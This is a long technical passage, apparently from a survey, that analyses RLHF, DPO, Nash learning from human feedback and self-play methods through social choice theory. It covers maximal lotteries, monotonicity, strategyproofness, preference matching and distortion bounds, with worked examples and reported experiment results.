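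The researchers then trained the three models with DPO, one profile at a time, and reproduced 65 of the 67 predicted violations. When they trained Qwen2.5 on 154 profiles at once, the results matched the formula less closely, because training on one prompt also changes the model's answers to other prompts. The formula is therefore less reliable for ordinary training, which uses many prompts at once.

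Proportional Borda avoids the problem. It multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(η × Borda score), where η is a fixed positive number. An annotator who ranks a response first gives it at least one more point than any other response, which raises its odds against each of them. The rule is also monotone and insensitive to the order of training stages. Holliday and colleagues show that a modified version of IPO would implement it. The rule would still have the Borda count's other faults, including its dependence on which responses developers include.

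## Training a model towards the maximal lottery

RLHF and DPO rank responses much as the Borda count does because they fit a single score to each response. Developers who want the maximal lottery have to train the policy directly on the pairwise comparisons instead. Two closely related methods do this by treating training as a game between two copies of the model.

### A game between two policies

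*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses, a and b, and estimates P(a ≻ b), the share of annotators who prefer a. In the running example, P(A ≻ B) is 0.65, P(B ≻ C) is 0.75 and P(C ≻ A) is 0.60. No set of scores for A, B and C can reproduce these three numbers, but a preference model can learn all of them.

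A preference model is also less sensitive than Borda scores to which responses developers sample, because the share of annotators who prefer A to B does not depend on how often that pair comes up. With limited data, the model will still estimate rare pairs badly.

In the game, each of two players chooses a policy and draws one response from it. The first player's payoff is the preference model's estimate of the probability that their response is preferred to the other, and the second player's payoff is 1 minus that. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can raise their average payoff by changing only their own policy. The game treats both players alike, so an equilibrium policy averages at least one half against every opponent.

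When there is no KL penalty, such a policy is a maximal lottery. If m(a, b) is the normalised margin, then

P(a ≻ b) = ½ + ½ m(a, b).

When two policies each draw a response, the first policy's expected payoff is one half plus half its expected normalised margin. If a policy scores at least one half against every opponent, then no lottery beats it in expected margin, so it is a maximal lottery by definition. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this and point out that an indifferent annotator must count as half a vote for each response. Ordinary labels meet this condition if indifferent annotators pick at random.

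The equilibrium is often a single response. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that, without ties, the equilibrium mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and then it mixes at least three. The paper also proves that, when annotators draw their rankings from the Luce model, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of responses n grows, roughly as 1/√n for three annotators and as 1/n for any even number of four or more. It presents the mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. But mixing becomes likely here because a small group is choosing among many nearly tied responses, which is also the cause of the paper's result on cycles. With only two responses, the equilibrium still gives the minority's choice no probability.

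### Self-play and the need for averaging

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one policy can play both sides. Two players who start from the same policy and learn in the same way always make the same updates, so only one needs to be stored. Their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), works as follows for a language model.

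1. Sample several responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Compare each response with the others, using annotators or a preference model.
3. Give each response its average win rate as a reward.
4. Adjust the policy slightly towards responses with high rewards, then sample again.

In the simplest version, step 4 multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × win rate) and rescales, where η sets the size of the step. If the three responses in the running example start with equal probabilities, their win rates are the Borda scores for even sampling (0.517 for A, 0.533 for B and 0.450 for C), so the first step favours B, as RLHF would. RLHF would keep using these scores as rewards, but SPO recalculates the win rates as the probabilities change. A's win rate therefore rises as B becomes more common, because A beats B.

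This continues round the cycle. The table uses η = 10, which is unrealistically large but makes the movement easy to see.

| Updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.06 |

Every update moves the policy further from the maximal lottery of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, as measured by KL divergence, so the policy never settles there. The maximal lottery ties with any policy here, so before rescaling, an update leaves the average log-probability of the responses, weighted by that lottery, unchanged. Rescaling then lowers this average, because the exponential function raises the total probability of the winning responses by more than it lowers that of the losing ones. With smaller steps, the policy still drifts away, but more slowly.

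The average of the policies does much better. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average over T updates is an approximate maximal lottery, with an error of at most 2R(T)/T. R(T) is the regret, or how much more the best fixed policy would have won against the same opponents. Under many learning rules, including this one with suitably small steps, R(T) grows more slowly than T, so the error shrinks to zero.

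To use the average, developers would have to store every version of the model and pick one at random for each prompt. Because this is expensive, the practical form of SPO instead returns the single version that does best on validation data, a choice the theorem does not cover. When Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on cyclic preferences over where it should walk, its position moved in full circles during training. It matched the expected pattern only on average, not at any one moment.

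This difficulty goes away when one policy beats all others by a fixed margin. The average then approaches that policy with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, apart from logarithmic factors, which is faster than the usual guarantee of 1/√T.

### What the KL penalty changes

Munos and colleagues add a penalty to the game. Each player loses τ times the KL divergence of their policy from the reference policy, and the other player gains that amount. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the penalty makes each player's payoff strictly concave in their own policy, so there is exactly one equilibrium. Without the penalty there can be many, for instance when annotators split evenly between two responses.

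The penalised equilibrium is no longer a maximal lottery. With a uniform reference policy, the running example gives these probabilities.

| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| τ = 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

A small penalty hardly changes the lottery here. As the penalty grows, the lottery moves towards the reference policy and the order of the responses changes. At τ = 1 all three probabilities are close to one third, but B is slightly ahead of A and C is last, which is the Borda order. This happens because a policy that has to stay nearly uniform faces a nearly uniform opponent, and a response's average result against a uniform opponent is its Borda score. A heavy penalty can therefore bring back the Borda rule, which NLHF was meant to replace.

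Holliday and colleagues prove that as τ shrinks to zero, any lottery the equilibria converge to is maximal, provided the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability. The result applies to exact equilibria, which training may not reach when the reference policy makes a response extremely unlikely.

With a suitable learning rule, the penalty also removes the need to average. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, in which the policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference policy, proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) × π_ref(y)^(ητ). Each update multiplies this blend by exp(η × win rate against the blend). The pull towards the reference policy damps the circling, so the latest policy itself converges to the penalised equilibrium.

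With suitable step sizes, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T updates is at most

8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

The guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty gets smaller. Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 in their experiments and ran 10,000 updates. At that τ, the bound is about 125,000/T, so it takes about 1.25 million updates to guarantee a divergence below 0.1. Convergence may be much faster in practice than in the worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that 10,000 updates are enough. It also assumes that each response has its own adjustable probability, but in a neural network, changing one response's probability changes others.

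### Results with language models

Munos and colleagues ran their experiments on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model with 3 billion parameters on 92,820 human comparisons. It agreed with held-out labels about 78% of the time, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. They then trained several policies from one starting model and had PaLM 2, a larger language model from Google, compare 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies.

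| Opponent during training | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| The current policy (self-play) | 48.9% |
| Blend with 12.5% weight on the reference policy | 59.8% |
| Blend with 75% weight on the reference policy | 28.4% |
| The reference policy alone | 14.8% |

Training against a fixed opponent produced a policy that beat that opponent 94% of the time and lost badly to nearly every other policy. Training against a blend worked best, which fits the theory. The comparison with RLHF is weaker evidence. Munos and colleagues say they did not set out to show that either method is better, since one used a preference model and the other a reward model. A high win rate also does not show that a policy is close to a maximal lottery, because there may have been no preference cycle on most of these posts.

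Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the lottery itself on a very small problem. They asked Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, for its favourite colour, and generated 2,048 comparisons from simulated people with known rankings. They trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with SPO, both without a KL penalty. The first test used the earlier example of five people choosing a colour, three of whom ranked blue first.

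| Simulated people | RLHF returned | SPO returned |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, three colours | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same five people without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | Green, always | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first two rows show the Borda reversal in an actual language model, and SPO avoiding it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe SPO's stable answer as independence of irrelevant alternatives. The answer is stable here because blue is the Condorcet winner in both cases. But in the running example, withdrawing C changed the maximal lottery.

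The third result is less convincing than it looks. To keep the model exploring, the researchers rewarded it for randomness and filled 10% of each training batch with colours drawn in equal numbers. Both measures push the model towards choosing each colour a third of the time, which is the right answer for a symmetric cycle. An uneven cycle like the running example would be a harder test, because the same push would lead away from the correct probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Swamy and colleagues tested three groups in various proportions, and SPO found the maximal lottery almost exactly, but their policy only chose among three options and didn't involve a language model. In the colour experiment, SPO also took the preference shares from a table, so the test left out the errors of a learned preference model.

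Holliday and colleagues ran a more demanding test on the three open models from their DPO experiments. For each model, theory predicted a noticeable change at τ = 0.01 on between 215 and 279 CoVal profiles. They trained a separate copy of the model for each of these profiles, using an implementation of Nash-MD, and compared the copy's probabilities with those given by the formula.

Agreement was good overall, except in some extreme cases where annotators strongly supported a response that the reference policy almost never gives. The formula assigned that response a probability near 1, but the trained model moved to a different response that had been more likely at the start. Changing the training settings did not fix this. A likely reason is that a model can learn only from responses it samples, and it would almost never sample one with a probability of, say, one in ten billion. DPO, which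 trains on a fixed set of labelled responses instead, followed its own formula closely on the same data. Holliday and colleagues conclude that one should be careful about citing properties of the exact equilibrium as reasons to recommend Nash-MD.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) adapts the approach to image generators. According to the paper, jumping straight to the best reply against the current model can be unstable, so the method adds a second KL penalty that keeps each new model close to the previous one.

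### When more support lowers a response's probability

Even exact training would not fix a problem in the voting rule. Suppose developers collected the labels for each pair separately, and five of the labels comparing A with B switch from B to A. The margin of A over B rises from 30 to 40, and the other margins stay at 50 and 20. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the maximal lottery changes as follows.

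| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50/100 = 0.50 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 30/100 = 0.30 |
| After | 50/110 = 0.45 | 20/110 = 0.18 | 40/110 = 0.36 |

A lost probability even though it gained support. To avoid losing to A, the lottery must balance the chance of returning B, which A beats, against the chance of returning C, which beats A. Because A now beats B by more, the lottery must return C twice as often as B, rather than one and a half times as often, and part of C's extra probability comes from A.

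This violates monotonicity, a condition that DPO always meets. The five labels had to be separate because nobody in the running example ranks B directly above A. If five of the 35 annotators with the ranking B, C, A moved A to the top, A would pass C as well as B, and A's probability would stay at 0.50.

A strong enough KL penalty can prevent the failure. With a uniform reference policy, the five labels lower A's probability from 0.51 to 0.47 at τ = 0.01, but raise it from 0.44 to 0.45 at τ = 0.1. Holliday and colleagues found a threshold of 1/8 for complete rankings, but this is too low for separate labels, which can contradict each other in ways that no set of rankings can. They prove that NLHF is monotone for every profile and reference policy if and only if τ is at least 3/8.

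Munos and colleagues set τ to 0.008, which is far below both bounds. Raising τ to 3/8 would remedy this, but a policy with a uniform reference would then return one of two responses only 79% of the time even if all annotators preferred it.

Failures are uncommon in the CoVal data. The table counts profiles where moving a response up or down in one annotator's ranking changed its probability by at least 0.01 in the wrong direction. A profile is sensitive if any such move changes the probability by at least 0.01 in either direction.

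| Base model, τ = 0.01 | Profiles with a failure | Share of sensitive profiles | Share of all 1,399 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 14 | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8 | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 3.5% | 0.4% |

At τ = 0.1, Holliday and colleagues found no failures for any of the three models. They also prove that NLHF, like DPO, fails positive involvement however large the penalty. At τ = 0.01, NLHF failed positive involvement or the matching condition for last places in 4% to 10% of sensitive profiles, compared with 14% to 20% for DPO at its usual setting.

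### When the order of training matters

Developers often train in stages, using the result of each stage as the reference policy for the next. Suppose they train first on the preferences of the 40 annotators who rank the responses A, B, C and then on those of the other 60, or in the opposite order. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform initial reference policy, the two orders give very different results.

| Training order | A | B | C |
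|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 first, then the 60 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| The 60 first, then the 40 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| All 100 together | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Unlike DPO, NLHF multiplies the probabilities by factors that depend on the opponent as well as the labels. The opponent is the policy itself, so the factors also depend on how earlier training stages changed it.

For 18% to 21% of all CoVal profiles, depending on the model, Holliday and colleagues found a way to split the annotators into two groups so that the order of training on them mattered at τ = 0.01. The effect was typically large, with a median of at least 0.35 of the probability moving between responses. In one case, the model would always return one response after training in one order and always a different one after the other. The true share of profiles could be higher, since they left out profiles with many different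 rankings and never separated annotators who agreed. But a profile counted if the order mattered for any of the splits they tried, so the figures do not measure how often an ordinary split, such as last year's annotators and this year's, would make the order matter. When they trained real models in both orders, large differences appeared in at least a third of the predicted cases.

### Weighing the failures against the axioms

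The case for maximal lotteries rests largely on population consistency, which concerns combining groups, and composition consistency, which concerns adding variants of a response. Holliday and colleagues argue that these properties are not clearly more compelling than monotonicity. That seems right in principle. Someone whose vote for a response makes it less likely has a fair complaint, and the rule's consistent treatment of merged groups does little to answer it.

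For language models, though, the two consistency conditions are useful in practice, and each still holds in part once the penalty is added. If two groups of annotators have each ranked all the responses, and each group's rankings would lead to the same lottery from the same reference policy, their combined rankings would lead to that lottery too, because the combined margins are weighted averages of the two groups' margins. Rewordings also change the result less than in DPO. Suppose annotators split evenly between B and a rewording B′, and the reference policy divides B's old probability between them. The penalised equilibrium then leaves the probabilities of A and C unchanged for any τ, whereas adding B′ in DPO changed which response came first.

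Monotonicity failures affected about 1% of CoVal profiles or fewer, and a moderate penalty removed them, whereas language models produce rewordings all the time. This evidence makes the failure of monotonicity a weak reason to prefer DPO. Dependence on training order is a stronger reason for developers who train in stages. They can avoid this dependence by pooling the old labels with the new ones and training again from the original reference policy, though this means repeating earlier work.

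### Sampling at low temperature

The guarantee applies to the lottery that training produces, but users may get a different lottery if developers lower the sampling temperature T. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as T approaches zero the model picks the most probable token almost every time.

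Suppose each response in the running example were a single token. The last column gives the expected majority margin of the resulting lottery against always returning C.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Margin against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 | −3.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.24 | −7.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −17.9 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −20 |

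At the lowest temperature every user gets A, although 60 of the 100 annotators prefer C. Removing unlikely options, another common practice, has a similar effect. If developers drop B and rescale the other probabilities, the model returns A with probability 0.625 and C with 0.375, and this lottery loses to C by 12.5. It loses because B, though the least likely response, is the only one that beats C.

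Lower temperatures are less of a problem for the aims of RLHF. With a uniform reference policy and single-token responses, halving the temperature has the same effect as halving β, and both move the policy towards the response with the highest reward. When there is a cycle, however, the most probable response in a maximal lottery is only one part of a mixture, and some other response beats it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the exact maximal lottery returns it every time, so temperature makes no difference.

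Real responses have many tokens, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Suppose the model can express religious comfort in ten equally likely ways that begin with different words, but has only one wording each for secular sympathy and practical steps. Each version of A then has a probability of 0.05, against 0.20 for B and 0.30 for C, and at a temperature near zero the model would always return C. If all ten versions of A began with the same word, and B and C each began with a different one, the model would choose A's first word and return A, even though the annotators' preferences are the same in both cases.

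Developers could avoid the mismatch by using the same temperature in training and deployment. Self-play would then compare responses drawn from the same distribution that users will receive responses from, and the equilibrium would apply to that distribution. The temperature should not be near zero, because a model that always returns the same text cannot produce a mixture.

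## What different lotteries cost in welfare, representation and honesty

Developers could aim for lotteries other than the maximal lottery. A simpler rule, random dictatorship, draws one annotator at random and returns that person's favourite response. In the running example, it returns A with probability 0.40, B with 0.35 and C with 0.25, the same lottery as linear pooling. Despite the name, it has no dictator in Arrow's sense, because every annotator has the same chance of deciding. We can compare it with the alternatives by whether annotators gain by lying, how well the result represents a divided group, and how much utility people get on average.

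### Random dictatorship and Gibbard's theorem

Under random dictatorship, an annotator's answer matters only if the rule draws that annotator, and the model then returns whatever they named. Naming anything but their real favourite can therefore only hurt them. Economists call a rule strategyproof if no annotator can get a better lottery by misreporting.

The maximal lottery is not strategyproof. Suppose some of the 35 annotators who rank the responses B, C, A report C, B, A instead, while everyone else is honest. Each false report lowers B's margin over C by 2. A's probability is proportional to that margin, so the false reports make these annotators' last choice less likely.

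| Annotators who misreport | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.204 | 0.306 |
| 24 | 0.038 | 0.385 | 0.577 |

These annotators rank A last, so the change helps them whatever their utilities are. By ranking B below its true place in their preferences, they even make the model return B more often. Annotators can also gain by misreporting their rankings under the Borda count. If six of the 40 annotators who rank the outputs A, B, C move B to last place, A overtakes B by 105 points to 104.

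Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that this problem is hard to avoid. His theorem covers rules that turn annotators' rankings of three or more responses into a lottery, where annotators may hold any strict ranking. If such a rule is strategyproof for annotators with expected-utility preferences, and never returns a response that everyone ranks below the same other response, it must draw an annotator with fixed probabilities and return that annotator's favourite. If the rule also treats all annotators alike (anonymity), the probabilities are equal.

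Random dictatorship gives annotators no reason to misreport their rankings because it ignores everything below first place, but this means it can miss a response that everyone ranks highly. Suppose the model could also return D, a reply that combines comfort, sympathy and practical steps, and that all 100 annotators rank D second. Random dictatorship never returns D. The 40 annotators who rank A first would prefer D to the drawn response whenever the model returns B or C, which happens 60% of the time. The figure is 65% for the 35 who rank B first and 75% for the other 25. If annotators have pairwise-comparison preferences, all 100 would therefore rather have D for certain than the random dictatorship lottery. D is also the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always returns it. Gibbard's efficiency condition does not rule out random dictatorship here, because no single response is worse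 than D for everyone.

How much honesty matters depends on who provides the labels. Hired annotators who will never use the model have little reason to lie, but users whose ratings shape the model they talk to may have a reason to, as may groups organised around a cause.

### Strategyproof rules for a narrower range of preferences

Gibbard's theorem needs at least three options. With two, majority voting is strategyproof, since voting for the worse response can only make it more likely. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues build on this fact in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). In their setting, each query offers the model two responses. Let α be the difference between the responses' features. Annotator n has weights θₙ and gains α·θₙ when the model returns the first response instead of the second. A model with parameters θ returns the first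 response with probability σ(α·θ), where σ is the logistic function. The annotator's average gain over a model that chooses by coin flip is then

θₙ · ψ(θ), where ψ(θ) = E[α(σ(α·θ) − ½)].

The vector ψ(θ), the model's impact, contains everything an annotator needs to know about the model. The achievable impacts, together with their limits, form a convex set, and each annotator's welfare is linear on it. Developers can therefore choose an impact first and then look for parameters that produce it.

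Wojtowicz and colleagues show that developers can settle each query by a separate vote without giving anyone a reason to lie, provided that more votes for a response never lower its probability and a unanimous vote decides the outcome. Following the majority on each query meets these conditions. So does returning each response in proportion to its votes, which has the same effect as random dictatorship. More rules qualify here than under Gibbard's theorem because preferences in this setting are linear, a narrower range than the theorem assumes. The result is harder to apply to a model that can write any text. With three responses, as in the running example, voting on each pair produces a cycle.

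Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single set of parameters can give every annotator the same average welfare as a random dictatorship would, either exactly or as closely as developers like, so developers don't need to train a separate model for each annotator. Ordinary reward fitting already comes close to a random dictatorship. If training and deployment use the same queries, a model that answers with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities has the same impact as one that picks a random labeller for each query and copies their choice.

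In the running example, suppose a user with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C sees each of the three pairs once. Copying random labellers gives this user an expected utility of 0.825 on A against B, 0.375 on B against C and 0.40 on C against A. The fitted probabilities give 0.74, 0.29 and 0.57 for the same pairs. Both totals are 1.60, because reward fitting preserves each response's total number of wins. The equivalence fails once developers train the policy further to maximise the reward.

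Other work deals with labellers who manipulate their labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe Median-of-MLEs (Kleine Buening and colleagues, 2026), a method that is approximately strategyproof when labels are noisy and limited in number. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the usual way to fit a reward. Taking a median limits what labellers can achieve by exaggerating, as it does when annotators report ideal lotteries.

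Random dictatorship can still produce very low welfare. Suppose 99 of 100 annotators slightly prefer response X to response Y, while the last would gain enormously from Y. The rule returns Y only 1% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for this reason, the best possible welfare can be arbitrarily many times higher than the welfare under any random dictatorship, unless only one person's welfare counts.

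Such extreme cases did not appear in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, where the rule lost a limited share of the possible welfare. The language model data covers 2,387 annotators from the collection that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released. Some of these annotators were worse off than under coin flips, whether the model maximised total welfare, used ordinary reward fitting or followed random dictatorship. Developers can prevent this by maximising total welfare subject to a minimum for each person, which amounts to giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. In the data, most of the resulting loss in total welfare came from a small number of annotators who could be protected only at a large loss to everyone else.

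### Matching the shares of a divided group

Random dictatorship gives each response a probability equal to the share of annotators who rank it first. When there are two responses, a maximal lottery gives all the probability to the one the majority prefers, even if that majority is only 51%. Ordinary RLHF often does much the same. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference collapse and points out that it can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the paper's example, people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, but the model favors apples by 90% to 10%.

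How often the trained policy returns apples depends on the weight of the KL penalty. A 70–30 split corresponds to a reward gap of log(7/3), or about 0.85. With a uniform reference policy and a penalty weight of 1, the policy returns apples exactly 70% of the time. Lowering the weight to about 0.39 raises this to 90%, and lowering it to 0.1, a common setting for DPO, raises it to 99.98%.

A policy satisfies preference matching if its probabilities keep the ratios in people's preferences, so a 70–30 split gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Xiao and colleagues propose this as one of three conditions for models that return distributions. The second, preference equivalence, is also meant to preserve ratios where possible. The third, group preference matching, requires fairness across subgroups when preferences do not fit a Bradley–Terry model. Xiao and colleagues prove that RLHF satisfies the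 first two conditions and fails the third. Their result for the first two is consistent with preference collapse because they mostly use "RLHF" to mean the reward model, and the collapse happens when developers train the policy on it.

No lottery can preserve all the ratios in the running example, for the same reason that no Bradley–Terry scores fit them. One could instead choose each of the three groups' favourites with probability proportional to the group's size, which again gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

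Preference matching and majority rule are incompatible even with two responses. If annotators split 51–49, matching gives the more popular response a probability of 0.51, while majority rule gives it a probability of 1. NLHF follows the majority, which raises the question of whether different payoffs in its game could produce matching. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study games in which a response earns a payoff Ψ(t) when a share t of annotators prefer it to the opposing response. NLHF uses Ψ(t) = t. They assume that no pair is exactly tied and ask which payoffs guarantee certain results.

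| Guarantee | Condition on a continuous payoff Ψ |
|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner always gets probability 1 | Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(½) when t is above ½, and less than Ψ(½) when t is below ½ |
| In addition, the policy mixes responses if there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) is at least 2Ψ(½) |
| The policy only returns responses from the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) equals 2Ψ(½), and Ψ(t) is less than Ψ(½) when t is below ½ |

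The Smith set is the smallest set of responses in which each one beats every response outside the set. In the running example it contains A, B and C but not the garbled strings. The conditions depend only on the direction of each majority, so a preference model with inaccurate percentages will still find a Condorcet winner if it gets those directions right.

Preference matching is much harder to achieve. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth, learnable payoff guarantees a unique equilibrium that matches a target policy, even if preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly. An equilibrium can mix several responses in proportions that don't reflect how many people prefer each one. In the running example, B has more first choices than C, but the maximal lottery gives B a lower probability.

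*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2025) aims for proportional shares directly. Its method uses pairwise comparisons to work out which mixtures of annotators could have produced them. In the running example, this is enough to find the exact shares. Anyone who ranks A first prefers it to both B and C, and only 40% prefer A to C, so at most 40% can rank A first. The same reasoning gives limits of 35% for B and 25% for C. The three limits add up to 100%, so each must be the true share.

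Pairwise data are usually less informative. If we add D, which everyone ranks second, the limit for D is 60%, because 60 annotators prefer it to A. Nobody ranks D first, but the same pairwise counts could come from a group in which 60 people do. Developers who want proportional results therefore benefit from asking annotators for their favourite or a full ranking.

Kim and colleagues report that their policy is monotone and Pareto efficient, reflects each group's share of the population, and limits how much a group can gain by manipulation. An adjustable version moves gradually from proportional shares towards always choosing the Condorcet winner.

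Proportional shares are more appealing when people really want different things than when labels differ by mistake. If all annotators prefer the same response but each picks it only 80% of the time, a policy that matches the labels returns the worse response to one user in five. Majority rule would remove this error. Ordinary labels do not separate mistakes from disagreement, so developers would need repeated labels from the same people to match only the disagreement.

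### How much average utility a rule can lose

Comparisons show which response someone prefers but not directly by how much. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure how much utility can be lost as a result. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method returns, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means people might get only half the average utility they could have had.

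The analysis rests on three main assumptions.

- Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and these utilities are on a common scale.
- Each person chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), with the same β for everyone.
- Many different people each compare one or a few pairs.

Here β measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. When β is small, people choose almost at random, and when it is large, they nearly always pick the response they like better. The weight of the KL penalty is a separate quantity, though it is also often written β.

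*Distortion of AI Alignment* proves that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

and that NLHF achieves this bound. For large β it is roughly β/2, which the paper writes as (½ + o(1))β, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as β grows. Without a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion is always above this bound but at most its square, and for large β it is at least about β.

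| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of NLHF | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable annotators make the guarantee worse. When choices are noisy, annotators who care a lot about a difference pick the better response more often than those who barely care, so strength of preference can be inferred from the error rate. If annotators make no mistakes, both groups always pick the better response, and strength of preference can't be inferred from their choices.

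An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β = 4.6 and 4.5% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 95.5% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.02. When the special response is compared with any other, the minority picks the special one 99% of the time, and the majority picks the other about 52.3% of the time. Overall, every response wins half of its comparisons with each other response, so no method can identify the special one. The special response has an average utility of about 0.045, compared with 0.019 for the others. If there are many responses, any method will probably miss the special one, and the average utility it achieves will be lower by a factor of about 2.34.

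The proof that NLHF never does worse is short. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is ¼. Its average slope between 0 and β is ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. For any responses x and y with average utilities U(x) and U(y), these two slopes give an upper limit on how often x wins:

P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ β(¼U(x) − ℓU(y)).

The inequality still holds when x and y come from two lotteries and we average over both. The NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility, so the left side cannot be negative. NLHF's average utility is therefore at least 4ℓ times the best possible, or about 43% of it when β is 4.6. The same argument works when developers keep both policies within a set KL divergence of the reference policy.

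RLHF can do far worse under such a limit. Suppose people have these utilities for three responses.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large majority | 1/β | 0 | 1 |
| Tiny minority | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose β is 10 and the minority is 2 people in 10,000. Both X and Y nearly always lose to Z, but Y wins slightly more often (0.025% of the time against 0.022%) because the minority picks it. If nearly all comparisons involve Z, the fitted reward therefore puts Y above X. If the reference policy also almost never returns Z, and the KL limit is too tight to change that, RLHF chooses between X and Y and returns Y almost every time. The average utility is about 0.1 for X and 0.0002 for Y, so RLHF's choice is about 500 times worse. In a similar example with β = 4.6 and a minority of 4%, it is about 5 times worse. *Distortion of AI Alignment* calls this growth in the loss as β rises exponential distortion.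 NLHF avoids the error because it compares X with Y directly, and about 73% of people prefer X.

RLHF's distortion can even be unbounded at a fixed β if developers do not draw the two responses in a pair independently. Some pairs may then appear much more often than the popularity of either response would suggest, and rare pairs have little effect on the fit.

These results make RLHF look worse than it may be in practice. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the reference policy generates. For a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, distortion in a typical setting is proportional to βB up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. With no mismatch, RLHF's distortion grows with β at the best possible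 rate, up to a constant factor.

Developers can keep B small by sampling the compared responses from the reference policy, but B can be large if they reuse comparisons of another model's responses. For the CoVal response that one base model gave a probability of about 0.00000000016, B would be at least 21 if developers had sampled the four options equally often.

Distortion is also a worst-case measure, so a method with a worse guarantee can do better on a particular profile. The table gives average utilities in the running example if each annotator's first choice is worth 1, their last choice is worth 0, and their middle choice is worth the amount shown.

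| Lottery | Middle choice worth 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 0.376 | 0.500 | 0.624 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.378 | 0.509 | 0.640 |
| DPO with a uniform reference policy and penalty weight 0.1 | 0.399 | 0.539 | 0.679 |
| Best possible | 0.425 | 0.550 | 0.710 |

DPO comes closest to the best possible in all three cases because it returns C only 2% of the time. The maximal lottery comes last, but its losses are modest. All these figures depend on a common utility scale, which someone has to supply, as with Harsanyi's theorem.

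### Giving different groups different lotteries

A high average can still leave some groups badly served. If the model has information about its users, it can return different lotteries to different people. In the running example, a model given each user's group could give everyone their favourite.

This becomes harder when groups overlap, because someone may be both young and religious but gets only one lottery. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns one policy for a chosen list of overlapping groups. With enough data, no fixed lottery has a noticeable advantage over this policy within any group on the list. The policy therefore meets the best distortion bound for every group. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

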